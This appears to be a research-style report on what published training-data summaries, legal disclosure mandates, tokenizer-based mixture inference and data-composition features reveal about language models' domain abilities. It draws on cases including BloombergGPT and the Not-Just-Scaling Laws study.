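The Llama reports became less specific about sources as the models improved. For Llama 1, Meta named seven sources and gave the share of each. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 67 percent of the data, and C4, a filtered version of the same archive, made up 15 percent. GitHub, Wikipedia and books made up 4.5 percent each, scientific papers 2.5 percent, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2 percent. For Llama 2, Meta described the sources only as a new mix of publicly available data, though it did report the languages in the data. For Llama 3, it gave four categories of data.

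Llama's total score in the audit fell from 10 to 6 and then rose to 8 over three releases. The total rose because Meta gave a fuller account of its hardware and of how it filtered and processed text. Over the same releases, the score for where the data came from fell from 2 to 1 to 0. Llama 3's higher total therefore reflects better documentation than Llama 2's for someone who wants to copy Meta's filters, but not for someone who wants to know how much German was in the training data.

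Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases across ten model families. The score fell in 11 pairs, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's scores started at 6 and ended at 3. An unchanged total can hide losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 lost three points, two of them for information about computing resources, and gained three others, including the one for domain composition.

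This is a problem for anyone who wants one set of criteria for a whole model family. Models that share a name may have been trained on different data, so an evaluator can't assume that a figure from an earlier report fills a gap in the latest one. Islam and Zaman accepted an earlier description only if the developer had explicitly stated that it still applied. They recommend that developers state with every release which older descriptions still apply, which would take them very little work.

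### What California and the European Union require

Two laws require developers to publish information about training data, including the data for closed models. California's AB 2013 set a deadline of January 1, 2026, for generative AI systems released since the start of 2022, and developers must also publish before each new release or substantial modification. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an archived copy of the law, lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Several items concern the datasets' legal status, such as whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information.

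The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data on a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains the form, which covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning. The summary is mainly meant to help people with legal rights in the data, such as copyright holders. The Commission also mentions that it could let companies that build on a model assess how diverse its data was, which is closer to evaluation.

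| What an evaluator would want to know | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers | One of three bands for each type, such as text or images |
| Kind of content | General characteristics | General characteristics, in prose |
| Share of each subject or language | No requirement | No requirement |
| Datasets | Sources or owners | Names of large public datasets; much less detail on licensed and private ones |
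| Websites | No separate item | The top 10% of scraped domain names by amount of content |
| Dates | Periods of collection and first use | Period of collection for scraped data |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Names of the models that produced it, if they are on the market |
| Overlap with benchmarks | No requirement | No requirement |

Under the European form, smaller companies need to list only the top 5 percent of domain names or the top 1,000.

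California's AB 2013 defines "training" a system to include testing and validating it. A developer could therefore describe its training and test data together, and an evaluator worried about contamination couldn't tell them apart.

### Who has complied, and who enforces the rules

The first disclosures in California gave little detail. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified specific datasets, according to *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) by the law firm Goodwin. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI grouped the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data. An evaluator relying on OpenAI's disclosure would have to derive the same criteria for a small, cheap model as for the company's best one.

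It remains unclear whether this is enough. Another law firm, Ervin Cohen & Jessup, says a single collective summary arguably conflicts with the purpose and text of AB 2013. It also points out that a developer would have to reveal little if a bare list of sources were enough, especially if several datasets came through one data broker.

AB 2013 contains no penalty of its own. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) suggests that the state's Unfair Competition Law could be used to enforce it. Popular AI reports that California's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce AB 2013.

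Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to stop California from enforcing the law against it. It argues that the law unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak, and that the law is too vague. On March 4, 2026, a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block enforcement while the case continued. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, the judge found xAI's claims about trade secrets too general because the company hadn't shown that it had unique datasets or processes that disclosure would destroy. An appeals court heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28. The duty to publish remains in force, and no court has settled the constitutional questions.

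California's defense of the law relies partly on the idea that training data can tell people something about a model's abilities. According to Popular AI, the state maintains that the training data summaries help people compare AI systems and work out where their biases or limitations might come from. That would be a good reason for the law if the summaries contained enough information.

The EU's disclosure duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the market before then have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty only since August 2, 2026. It can demand corrections and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The office doesn't check whether a developer used any particular work.

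Large developers were slow to comply during the first year. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* later counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. That count predates the AI Office's enforcement powers and includes no models from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. Maynard attributes most of the absences to the later deadline for older models, but Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) had already criticized Mistral for releasing new models without a proper summary after the rules took effect. There is no official list of summaries, so an evaluator has to search for each one.

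### Deriving a criterion from a summary

A hospital might use the European summary of a new model's training data to decide whether to hold the model to a medical criterion. The form has three size bands for text, which Maynard gives as less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, are all in the top band, so the band does not distinguish between them.

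The middle band is hardly more informative, because its upper limit is 10,000 times its lower one. If the hospital knew that 2 percent of the text was medical, the amount could still be anything from 20 million to 200 billion tokens. And it wouldn't learn that percentage from the summary, because the Commission expressly doesn't require the exact mix of sources.

The names of websites and datasets are more useful. If a medical publisher's site is on the list, the model trained on some medicine. But the hospital could have assumed that about any large model. It also needs to know how much medical text there was, and the list doesn't show whether it was a thousand articles or ten million.

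A domain's absence from the summary is no evidence that the model wasn't trained on it. Developers can leave nine-tenths of the scraped domain names off the list and describe licensed data in general terms, and a public dataset such as a web archive can contain pages on any subject.

An evaluator could set priorities by sorting the listed websites by language and testing the languages with few sites first. But the list favors websites with a lot of content, so a language whose speakers write mostly on small sites could be missing even if the model read many of them. The hotel that wanted to compare French with Icelandic would find plenty of French sites but might misjudge how much Icelandic the model read. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, also reported doubts about whether developers should count the top 10 percent separately for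 text, images and other types of data, or all together. If they count everything together by file size, sites full of video could displace sites full of text from the list.

Open Future suspects that all the major developers pretrain on much the same public text, and expects their lists of websites to be almost identical. If so, even a perfect list would lead an evaluator to the same priorities for every model. Open Future made this prediction before the major developers had filed their summaries, but anyone with a few of the newer ones could now check it.

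Some fields do support a test. If a developer gives the last date on which it collected data, an evaluator can ask the model about later events and see whether it admits ignorance or invents an answer. If the summary lists audio as training data, the evaluator might consider testing audio. If the developer names a teacher model in the field for synthetic data, the evaluator can check whether the student shares the teacher's known strengths and weaknesses. But a developer can fill in the whole form correctly without giving an evaluator enough information to derive a criterion, with a level of performance, for any domain such as medicine, law or Icelandic.

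### Reasons for withholding the mix

Developers give several reasons for publishing so little about their training data. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies often call this information proprietary, or warn that sharing it would weaken their market position and endanger society. In its appeal, xAI argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. Copyright is another likely motive, since a precise list of works would help people suing a developer.

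Open Future doubts that a completed European summary would reveal any real trade secret, because the developers all draw on the same public text. This argument is more convincing for a list of sources than for their proportions. Meta and the Allen Institute for AI both trained many small models to find a good mix, and a competitor who could copy the result would save that expense. The Commission accepted a similar argument for secrecy when it left the exact mix out of the form. This omission is unfortunate for evaluators, who need the proportions most.

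A developer could meet both interests by giving the details to an outside evaluator in confidence. The audit's indicator for this requires a developer to name at least one independent party with direct access to the training data. None of the 41 entries met it. This hardly matters for the 14 models with open data, because anyone can get the data.

### What a full list would leave out

Disclosing more detail about training data might not be enough. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that knowing what is in a dataset tells people little about why it is there. Developers build datasets by trial and error, but the documentation they write afterwards presents the process as a tidy sequence of steps, which hides choices that someone might have contested. Orr gives the example of web crawlers, the programs that collect pages. Outsiders don't know how the crawlers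 of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discover new pages or decide which to collect first, though research on other crawlers has found that such decisions can favor older, well-linked, English-language sites of established institutions.

Orr is concerned with accountability, that is, whose work a company used, whose interests it protected and how anyone could object. An evaluator needs less, and would benefit from the exact proportions of the training data even without knowing why the company chose them.

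Why a developer chose its data mix also matters for testing. Two developers could report the same share of mathematics in their training data, but if one of them tuned its mix to a benchmark, as the Llama 3 and OLMo 3 teams did, its score on that benchmark deserves more suspicion. Neither California's law nor the European form requires a developer to explain how it chose the mix.

### Estimating the mix from the tokenizer

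When a developer doesn't publish the mix of its training data, outsiders can sometimes estimate part of it from the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Many tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters (strictly, bytes), finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a body of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It then recounts the pairs and merges again, repeating this tens of thousands of times. Developers often publish the ordered list of merges because people need it to run the model. The order shows which pairs were most common in the text used to build the tokenizer.

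Hayase and colleagues turned this into a way of estimating proportions in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024). A small invented example illustrates the idea. Suppose that the text was a mix of English and Spanish, and that samples of the two languages contain these pairs per thousand:

| Pair | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30 | 0 |
| u + e | 2 | 14 |
| w + h | 5 | 0 |

Let *s* be the Spanish share. If the tokenizer merged "th" before "ue", then "th" must have been at least as common in the mix:

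30(1 − *s*) ≥ 2(1 − *s*) + 14*s*

This gives *s* ≤ 2/3, so at most 67 percent of the text was Spanish. If the next merge was "ue", ahead of "wh", then

2(1 − *s*) + 14*s* ≥ 5(1 − *s*)

and *s* ≥ 3/17, or about 18 percent. Two merges have narrowed the Spanish share to between 18 and 67 percent, and thousands more can narrow it much further.

In general, let *w*ᵢ be the share of category *i*, and let *c*ᵢ(*p*) be how often pair *p* occurs in a sample of that category after all the earlier merges. If the tokenizer chose pair *m* at some step, then for every other pair *p*

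Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(*m*) ≥ Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(*p*)

The samples never match the original text exactly, so no set of shares will satisfy every condition. A computer instead searches for the shares that come closest to satisfying them all.

These estimates are most believable for languages and code, whose common pairs are very different. English medical and legal texts share most of their common pairs, so the method has much less evidence for telling them apart. The estimates also depend on which categories the investigator includes. If the original text contained Portuguese but the investigator has no Portuguese sample, the method will probably count much of the Portuguese as Spanish.

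The estimate's greatest weakness is that it describes the text used to build the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. A developer might give rare languages more weight in the tokenizer so that it doesn't split their words into too many pieces, or might reuse someone else's tokenizer. About 100,000 of Llama 3's 128,000 tokens came from a tokenizer that OpenAI had published, and Meta added the other 28,000 to improve support for languages other than English. An estimate based on OpenAI's tokens would describe OpenAI's text, and one based on Meta's additions would exaggerate how multilingual Meta's text was.

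A tokenizer also gives no information about the total number of tokens, changes to the mix during training, or post-training. Researchers can avoid the problem of borrowed tokenizers by estimating composition from text the model generates. An evaluator who has only the tokenizer might reasonably conclude that the developer expected a lot of code or Korean, and test those early. Dropping a language from the tests because its estimate was low would be a mistake.

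## BloombergGPT: a finance corpus and the finance tests built around it

In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described a language model it had trained largely on its own archives. It released neither the model nor the archives, but it published the number of tokens from each source. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) report in *BloombergGPT* that the model had 50 billion parameters and that just over half of its corpus consisted of financial documents, a collection they named FinPile. Because so much of the corpus covers one subject, this should be an easy case for the data-based argument.

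| Source | Tokens | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Financial web pages | 298 billion | 42.0% |
| News from other publishers | 38 billion | 5.3% |
| Company filings | 14 billion | 2.0% |
| Press releases | 9 billion | 1.2% |
| Bloomberg's own news and analysis | 5 billion | 0.7% |
| General text | 345 billion | 48.7% |

The general text came from Wikipedia and two public collections, C4 and the Pile. The Pile includes web pages, books, code, court opinions and scientific papers. Bloomberg stopped training after 569 billion of the 709 billion tokens because the error on held-out text was no longer falling.

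This table is enough to show that the model should be tested on finance, but it is hard to work out more specific tests from it. Web pages make up 82 percent of FinPile, and Bloomberg sorted them mainly by country, so the labels don't separate a bond prospectus from a column on saving for retirement. The amount of data in each category is also a poor guide to what to test first. The Pile contributed about 24.5 billion tokens of biomedical papers and abstracts, compared with 14.5 billion tokens of company filings, so an evaluator who started with the largest categories would have tested biomedicine before testing whether the model could understand an annual report.

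### Where Bloomberg's tests came from

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether good financial text would improve results on financial tasks, and they also needed a model that met Bloomberg's needs. They tested the model on five public financial datasets and twelve internal Bloomberg datasets, and used 42 general tasks to check that specializing in finance had not weakened its general abilities. They explained that public tests reflect which datasets are available, and that these may have little to do with how people will use a model. The internal tests were closer to Bloomberg's intended uses.

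Bloomberg's internal tests depended heavily on knowledge of the business. In sentiment analysis, a model labels a text as positive, negative or neutral. A headline announcing 10,000 job cuts is bad news in ordinary English, but Bloomberg wanted labels that reflected investors' view of the company, which the cuts might improve. Another test asked whether a story reflected well on a company's environmental and social policies. Two annotators, often financial experts, labeled each text, and a third broke ties. FinPile could supply articles for such a test, but people who knew what Bloomberg's clients wanted chose the question and the right answer.

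One test, though, was based directly on the corpus. Wu and colleagues collected documents of every FinPile type that were newer than the training text and measured how well each model predicted them. BloombergGPT predicted every type better than the other models did. Its lead was largest on filings, which the team attributed to the lack of PDF documents in other corpora.

### Scores against the models of its time

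The comparison models were GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). The first four rows below show F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. The last row shows accuracy.

| Public financial task | BloombergGPT | GPT-NeoX | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news (FPB) | 51.1 | 44.6 | 48.7 | 50.3 |
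| Sentiment toward a named target (FiQA) | 75.1 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 53.1 |
| Facts in headlines about gold | 82.2 | 73.2 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| Names in credit agreements | 60.8 | 61.0 | 57.5 | 55.6 |
| Questions on earnings reports (ConvFinQA) | 43.4 | 30.1 | 27.9 | 36.3 |

BloombergGPT came first on four of the five tasks and missed first place on the other by 0.2 points. It averaged 62.5 on five internal sentiment tasks, while the best rival averaged 35.8. Some of that gap probably has little to do with financial knowledge. The rivals scored between 14 and 21 on news about companies, where random guessing among three labels would score at least 33, so they may have misinterpreted the labels. BloombergGPT led by only one point on social media posts.

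Predicting a document well also did not guarantee extracting information from it well. BloombergGPT's advantage in predicting text was greatest for filings, yet it scored lowest of the four models at finding the names of people, organizations and places in them, with 58.8 against BLOOM's 64.9. It came first again, with 66.7, when the task was to give the stock tickers of the companies mentioned.

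Bloomberg's model also did well outside finance. It scored 39.2 on MMLU, about the same as BLOOM and three points above the other two rivals, and averaged 61.2 on reading comprehension, compared with 50.2 for the best rival. This makes the financial results harder to interpret, because a model that reads better in general should also do better on financial text. It had also trained on more tokens than any rival. In slides for a May 2023 workshop, Wu and colleagues listed the effect of domain-specific data as one of their two research questions. Answering it properly would have required a second model of the same size and design, trained without FinPile. They credited their curated data first, then their tokenizer and then the architecture, but they didn't measure each contribution separately.

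### GPT-4 takes the same tests

Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the public tasks. OpenAI had not documented an emphasis on finance in either model, but it had published so little about GPT-4's training data that outsiders could not tell how much financial text it contained.

| Public financial task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
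|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news (FPB) | 51 | 79 | 86 |
| Sentiment toward a named target (FiQA) | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 |
| Facts in headlines about gold | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 |
| Names in credit agreements | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
| Questions on earnings reports (ConvFinQA) | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 |

GPT-4 scored higher than BloombergGPT on four of the five finance tests, and by more than 30 points on two of them. BloombergGPT did better than both GPT-4 and ChatGPT at finding names, and better than ChatGPT on the headlines test.

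The comparison is inexact because Li and colleagues couldn't run BloombergGPT and took its scores from Bloomberg's paper. Their dataset of news headlines had six categories and Bloomberg's had nine, so the four-point difference there means little. On the earnings questions, BloombergGPT was given the correct answers to earlier questions in each conversation, while GPT-4 had to build on its own answers, including any mistakes. GPT-4 still led by 33 points, which is hard to dismiss given that disadvantage.

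It is less certain what GPT-4 had that BloombergGPT lacked. Li and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI models were larger. The OpenAI models had also gone through post-training, while Bloomberg tested its model without any. Comparing the two pretraining corpora would not have revealed this difference in post-training, even if OpenAI had published everything about its corpus.

Domain data still mattered a great deal for some tasks. A conditional random field, an older and much simpler statistical model, scored 82.7 at finding names after training on similar credit agreements, far above GPT-4, but only 17.2 after training on a general dataset. On the headline task, a small fine-tuned model scored 95.4. The two high-scoring models had trained on labeled examples of the task being tested, which match the test much more closely than a corpus with a lot of finance in it.

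### Choosing the subject and predicting the winner

FinPile pointed to the right subject for testing, but so did Bloomberg's business. Bloomberg had gathered financial documents because its clients work in finance, and it tested finance for the same reason. The agreement between corpus and tests is therefore weak evidence that anyone needs the corpus to choose the tests. The corpus gave almost no guidance on finer choices, such as whether to test tickers or attitudes toward environmental policy.

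Predicting which model would do best is a separate matter, and the amount of finance in the training data was a good guide to that only for a while. In early 2023, a bank choosing among the four models in Bloomberg's paper would have done well to pick the one with the most finance in its training data. By that summer, the same rule would have led the bank to reject GPT-4, the best model on most of the public tests.

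In A-Team Insight's *Inside Bloomberg's ASKB Roadmap*, on the company's plans as of April 2026, Wayne Barlow, the head of Bloomberg's Terminal products, describes BloombergGPT as a research model that is "not used at all" in any product. Bloomberg now combines commercial models, open-weight models and small models of its own. According to The TRADE's *Bloomberg embeds agentic AI into the Terminal*, its assistant ASKB bases its answers on Bloomberg's proprietary data and links to the sources. Bloomberg's archives are still valuable, but much of their value now comes from supplying documents when a client asks a question. Barlow adds that Bloomberg checks each new model against internal targets. This lets the company require the same level of performance when it replaces a model.

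### Specialized and general models since 2025

Bloomberg trained its model from scratch, but developers now usually make a specialized model by taking a general one and continuing to train it on text from a domain. This allows a much better experiment, because an evaluator can compare the specialized model with the one it came from.

He, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, tested language models on 973 mostly Chinese financial documents into which they had inserted errors, such as a growth rate that contradicts a table. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had an F1 score of 9.9. Of two finance models descended from it, Dianjin-R1 scored higher, at 15.8, and Fin-R1 scored lower, at 3.2. The newer Qwen3-8B, with no financial specialization, scored 40.0, and GPT-4o scored 48.3. Choosing a better starting model made far more difference than financial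 training did. Training on the right task did help, though, as fine-tuning Qwen3-14B to find errors improved its score by 10.7 percent.

In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models against share price movements, which no annotator controls. They gave the models the management commentary from 45,964 quarterly reports by American companies and asked how each share price would respond relative to the market. They then compared the models' rankings of the companies with the real ones. As a group, the finance models did better than the general models for the first trading day, but not reliably for the day after. The strongest individual results came from general Qwen models but were still modest. With the commentary alone, Qwen3-32B's rankings had an average correlation of 0.07 with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect. The largest general models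 in the study had 32 billion parameters and the largest finance model had 14 billion, so size may explain why a general model came first.

Developers of new finance models report better results. The 32-billion-parameter model in *FEVO* (2025) beat GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 on most of the financial benchmarks its developers used. It also beat a version built from an ordinary Qwen model without the pretraining on financial knowledge, which is good evidence that the added text helped. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports the top scores on three financial benchmarks. But in both cases the developers chose the tests for their own model.

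The pattern in law is similar. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports average scores on the ChJGBench benchmark of 0.37 and 0.45 for two older legal models and 0.75 for Gemini 3 Pro. But on the part that measures legal knowledge, the paper's newly trained model scored 0.689 and Gemini 0.644. *LegalOne* (2026) excludes existing legal models from its comparison as too far behind. Its own legal model with 1.7 billion parameters clearly outperformed the general Qwen3 model of the same size and was comparable to one with 8 billion. This improvement from legal training is useful to a law firm that has to run a small model on its own computers.

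In medicine, *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models and found that general models consistently outperformed medical ones, although the medical models did well for their size. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) compared medical models with the general models they were built from on questions about scientific articles, and only one pair differed significantly. In *HIVMedQA* (2025), a test of advice for clinicians treating HIV, Google's MedGemma often came second, but the other medically fine-tuned models did no better than general ones.

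The best-known medical dispute concerns finished products. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with tools such as OpenEvidence, which many American physicians use. Gemini answered 97.4 percent of licensing exam questions correctly and OpenEvidence 89.6 percent, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The best general model scored 88.0 percent and OpenEvidence 62.6 percent on realistic health conversations. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2026, although at least one referee objected, arguing in the *Peer Review File* that design flaws undermine its conclusions.

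Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They showed 149 physicians pairs of unlabeled answers to questions in their own specialty, one from OpenEvidence and the other from Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence's answer for accuracy more often than its rival's, by 25 percentage points. OpenEvidence had an advantage because the questions came from its own users, and it also sent out the surveys. On questions from HealthBench, an outside benchmark, the margin fell to 14 points.

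Neither study can isolate the effect of medical training data, because a product's search system and answer style also affect its score. Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, points to a larger gap, the lack of independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

As of late 2026, a model's domain label is a poor predictor of its rank. The strongest general models beat most older specialized ones in all three fields. But a recent base model with good domain training can match or beat them on that domain's tests, especially for its size, so a hospital or bank needs to include both kinds in its trial.

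### Building a test from raw text

Bloomberg needed annotators to turn documents into tests. Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025), in *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, automated the job. Their program takes a collection of documents on a subject and produces sentences with the end missing, which a model has to complete. They tried it on papers from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, in artificial intelligence, social physics, population biology and economics. It works as follows:

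1. It extracts about 300 key phrases, such as "reinforcement learning", from the abstracts, after removing general academic words and merging phrases with nearly the same meaning.
2. For each key phrase, it finds sentences in the full papers that are close to it in meaning, according to a small language model that represents meanings as lists of numbers.
3. It lists the technical words that are typical of those sentences. One version counts how often a word occurs. The other also favors words that occur with few other key phrases, usually by multiplying the count by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of key phrases and *n* the number whose sentences contain the word.
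4. It cuts a sentence just before one of these words, leaving at least ten tokens of context, and repeats this until it has 50 items for each key phrase.

Applied to finance, the program might find the sentence "After the merger failed to produce the expected profits, the company recorded an impairment of goodwill" and remove "goodwill". It records how highly the model under test ranks the right token. If the model gives two other tokens a higher probability, the rank is 3. For a target of several tokens, the program averages their ranks. Sharma and colleagues then discard the best and worst 20 percent of all ranks and average the rest, so that a few very bad predictions don't dominate the score. A lower score is better.

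This format suits base models and avoids a weakness of multiple-choice tests that Sharma and colleagues found in MMLU, where reordering the options changed which models scored higher.

To validate the method, they wrote 281 items by hand from a deep learning textbook and gave this test and the program's test to six base models. The models' scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.99. They had no handmade tests for the other three subjects, so they compared the program's items with items written by Claude. Claude's test for artificial intelligence had a correlation of 0.91 with the handmade one. They also continued training Llama 2 7B on different subjects. As expected, training on computational linguistics improved its artificial intelligence score more than training on materials science did.

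The correlation of 0.99 is limited evidence because it comes from six models with at most 8 billion parameters. The handmade test also used the same format, so the agreement shows that the program can replace a person who writes sentence completions, but not that a model with a good score could review a paper or advise a client.

Sharma and colleagues claim that their method removes contamination because anyone can build a new test from new documents. But their own documents came from RedPajama, a public collection made for training language models, so some of the models may have trained on the sentences in the test. An evaluator who followed the data-based argument literally and built the test from a model's own training corpus would guarantee that the model had trained on the test's text. Bloomberg took a better precaution by using later documents in its text-prediction test.

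The method also can't test what the documents leave out, which limits its content validity. *HIVMedQA* suggests that medical corpora contain plenty of formal knowledge but little of the informal conversation and routine paperwork in which clinicians reason about patients. A program that makes questions by removing the last word of a passage can't make them from discussions that nobody wrote down. Even when the text exists, completing it may require no judgment. Given the headline about job cuts, the program could hide "jobs" and check whether the model supplies it, but Bloomberg's annotators judged whether investors would welcome the cuts.

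Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, start from such judgments. They took 20,443 criteria that experts had written for grading answers in finance and law, grouped them by the ability each one requires, and scored models on every group. One criterion, for example, requires an answer to identify the right cash-flow item before calculating a ratio. Grouping the criteria can show that a model does the arithmetic correctly but often starts from the wrong line of the accounts. The drawback is that experts have to write the criteria first, while Sharma and colleagues' program needs only new documents.

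## Ninety-two open models: how well data composition predicts benchmark scores

BloombergGPT was one model with one unusual corpus, so nobody could separate the effect of its financial text from the effects of its size and design. Comparing many models makes this easier. If data composition is a good guide to abilities, adding a model's data mix to its size and number of training tokens should improve predictions of its test scores. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) measured the improvement.

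### The models and their features

The study covers 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues left out fine-tuned models, merged models and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. They also required a published parameter count and token count. For each model they recorded:

- its architecture, such as the number of parameters, the number of layers and the way it encodes the position of each token
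- its pretraining data, meaning the total number of tokens, the percentages of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing, and the share of English
- features of the text that the model produces without a prompt

The data categories are broad because developers seldom describe their mixes in more detail, and many models had missing values even for these categories. The study therefore can't show whether a model trained on more medical text does better at medicine. It tests the data-based argument only at the level of detail outsiders can usually get.

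### From features to a predicted score

Researchers had long predicted a model's error on text from its size alone, using formulas called scaling laws. A well-known one is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = ((*N*₀/*N*)^(*a*/*b*) + *D*₀/*D*)^*b*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the other four constants to the results of earlier models. The error *L* falls as either *N* or *D* grows. The formula has no term for what the tokens contain, so a trillion copies of the word "the" would count as much as a trillion tokens of textbooks.

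Liu and colleagues replaced this with a more general prediction. For a benchmark *T* and a model *M*,

predicted score = *f*(architecture of *M*, data of *M*)

with a separate function *f* for each benchmark. If the architecture consists only of the parameter count and the data only of the token count, this has the same inputs as a scaling law.

They built each function from decision trees, using a program called XGBoost. A tree is a series of questions about a model, such as whether it trained on more than a trillion tokens and then whether more than 20 percent of them were code. Each path through the questions ends in a number. The program adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left, and the prediction is the sum of the numbers from all the trees. Trees can capture effects that a simple formula would miss, such as code helping up to a certain share of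 the data and hurting beyond it.

Liu and colleagues used cross-validation to avoid testing the predictor on models it had been fitted to. They split the models into three groups, fitted the trees to two groups and predicted the scores of the third, then repeated this until each group had been the test group once. They chose the trees' settings using a second round of cross-validation within each training portion. They started with only parameter and token counts as features, then kept adding whichever feature reduced the error most, until no addition reduced it noticeably.

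### How far off the predictions were

The measure of success is the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted score and the real one:

MAE = (1/*n*) Σ |real score − predicted score|

Suppose three models score 12, 30 and 48 percent on HumanEval, and the predictions are 20, 27 and 38. The errors are 8, 3 and 10 points, so the mean absolute error is 21/3 = 7 points. An error counts the same whether the prediction is too high or too low.

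The table gives the errors in percentage points. The first column of numbers is the error from guessing that every model gets the median score of the training models.

| Benchmark | Median guess | Parameters and tokens | All selected features |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 |
| Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 |
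| MMLU with five worked examples | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 12.26 | 3.93 | 3.18 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 |

The extra features reduced the error on all 12 benchmarks in the study, by between 3 and 28 percent. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds, and the improvement was statistically significant every time. But parameter and token counts account for most of the total reduction in error. On MMLU, they remove more than 8 points, and everything else removes less than half a point. Even on Lambada, the most favorable case for the data-based argument, the extra features account for only 2.66 points of a total reduction of about 10.

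Some of the improvement comes from architecture, which the extra features also include. Most of it probably comes from data, since the most influential features either described the data or were closely related to size, while choices such as the position encoding had minor effects. The improvement might be a little smaller on new models, because Liu and colleagues selected features by how much they reduced the prediction error on this collection.

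### Setting a pass mark

Suppose a company will accept a coding model only if it scores at least 60 percent on HumanEval, and the predicted score for a candidate is 65. If the errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 6.93 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8.7, so the candidate has a 28 percent chance of falling below the pass mark. To be 95 percent sure that a model will pass, the company would need a predicted score of about 74, or about 77 if the prediction used only the number of parameters and training tokens. Knowing the data and architecture therefore reduces the safety margin from 17 points to 14, which is still too wide for choosing between two good models.

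HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 1.15 points gained from the extra features equal about two problems. Anyone who can download the model can run the test, which usually takes less effort than reconstructing the training mix. A prediction is more useful to a developer who hasn't yet trained the model, or to a buyer who needs to shorten a long list of candidates.

A prediction could also help an evaluator notice a suspicious score. If a model scores 25 points above the score predicted from its size and data, the developer may have found a better method, or the training data may have included the test or something very like it. The evaluator can't tell which from the prediction alone.

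### How much code

Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to find out which features mattered. This method from game theory divides credit for a joint result among the players who contribute to it. Here the players are the features and the result is the predicted score. A feature's value is the average change in the prediction from adding it to different combinations of the other features.

A high share of code raised the predicted score on HumanEval and lowered it on HellaSwag, Lambada and two other language benchmarks. The drop appeared at around 20 to 25 percent code. Liu and colleagues suggest 15 to 25 percent as a compromise between programming and language performance. Llama 3, with 17 percent code, is within this range.

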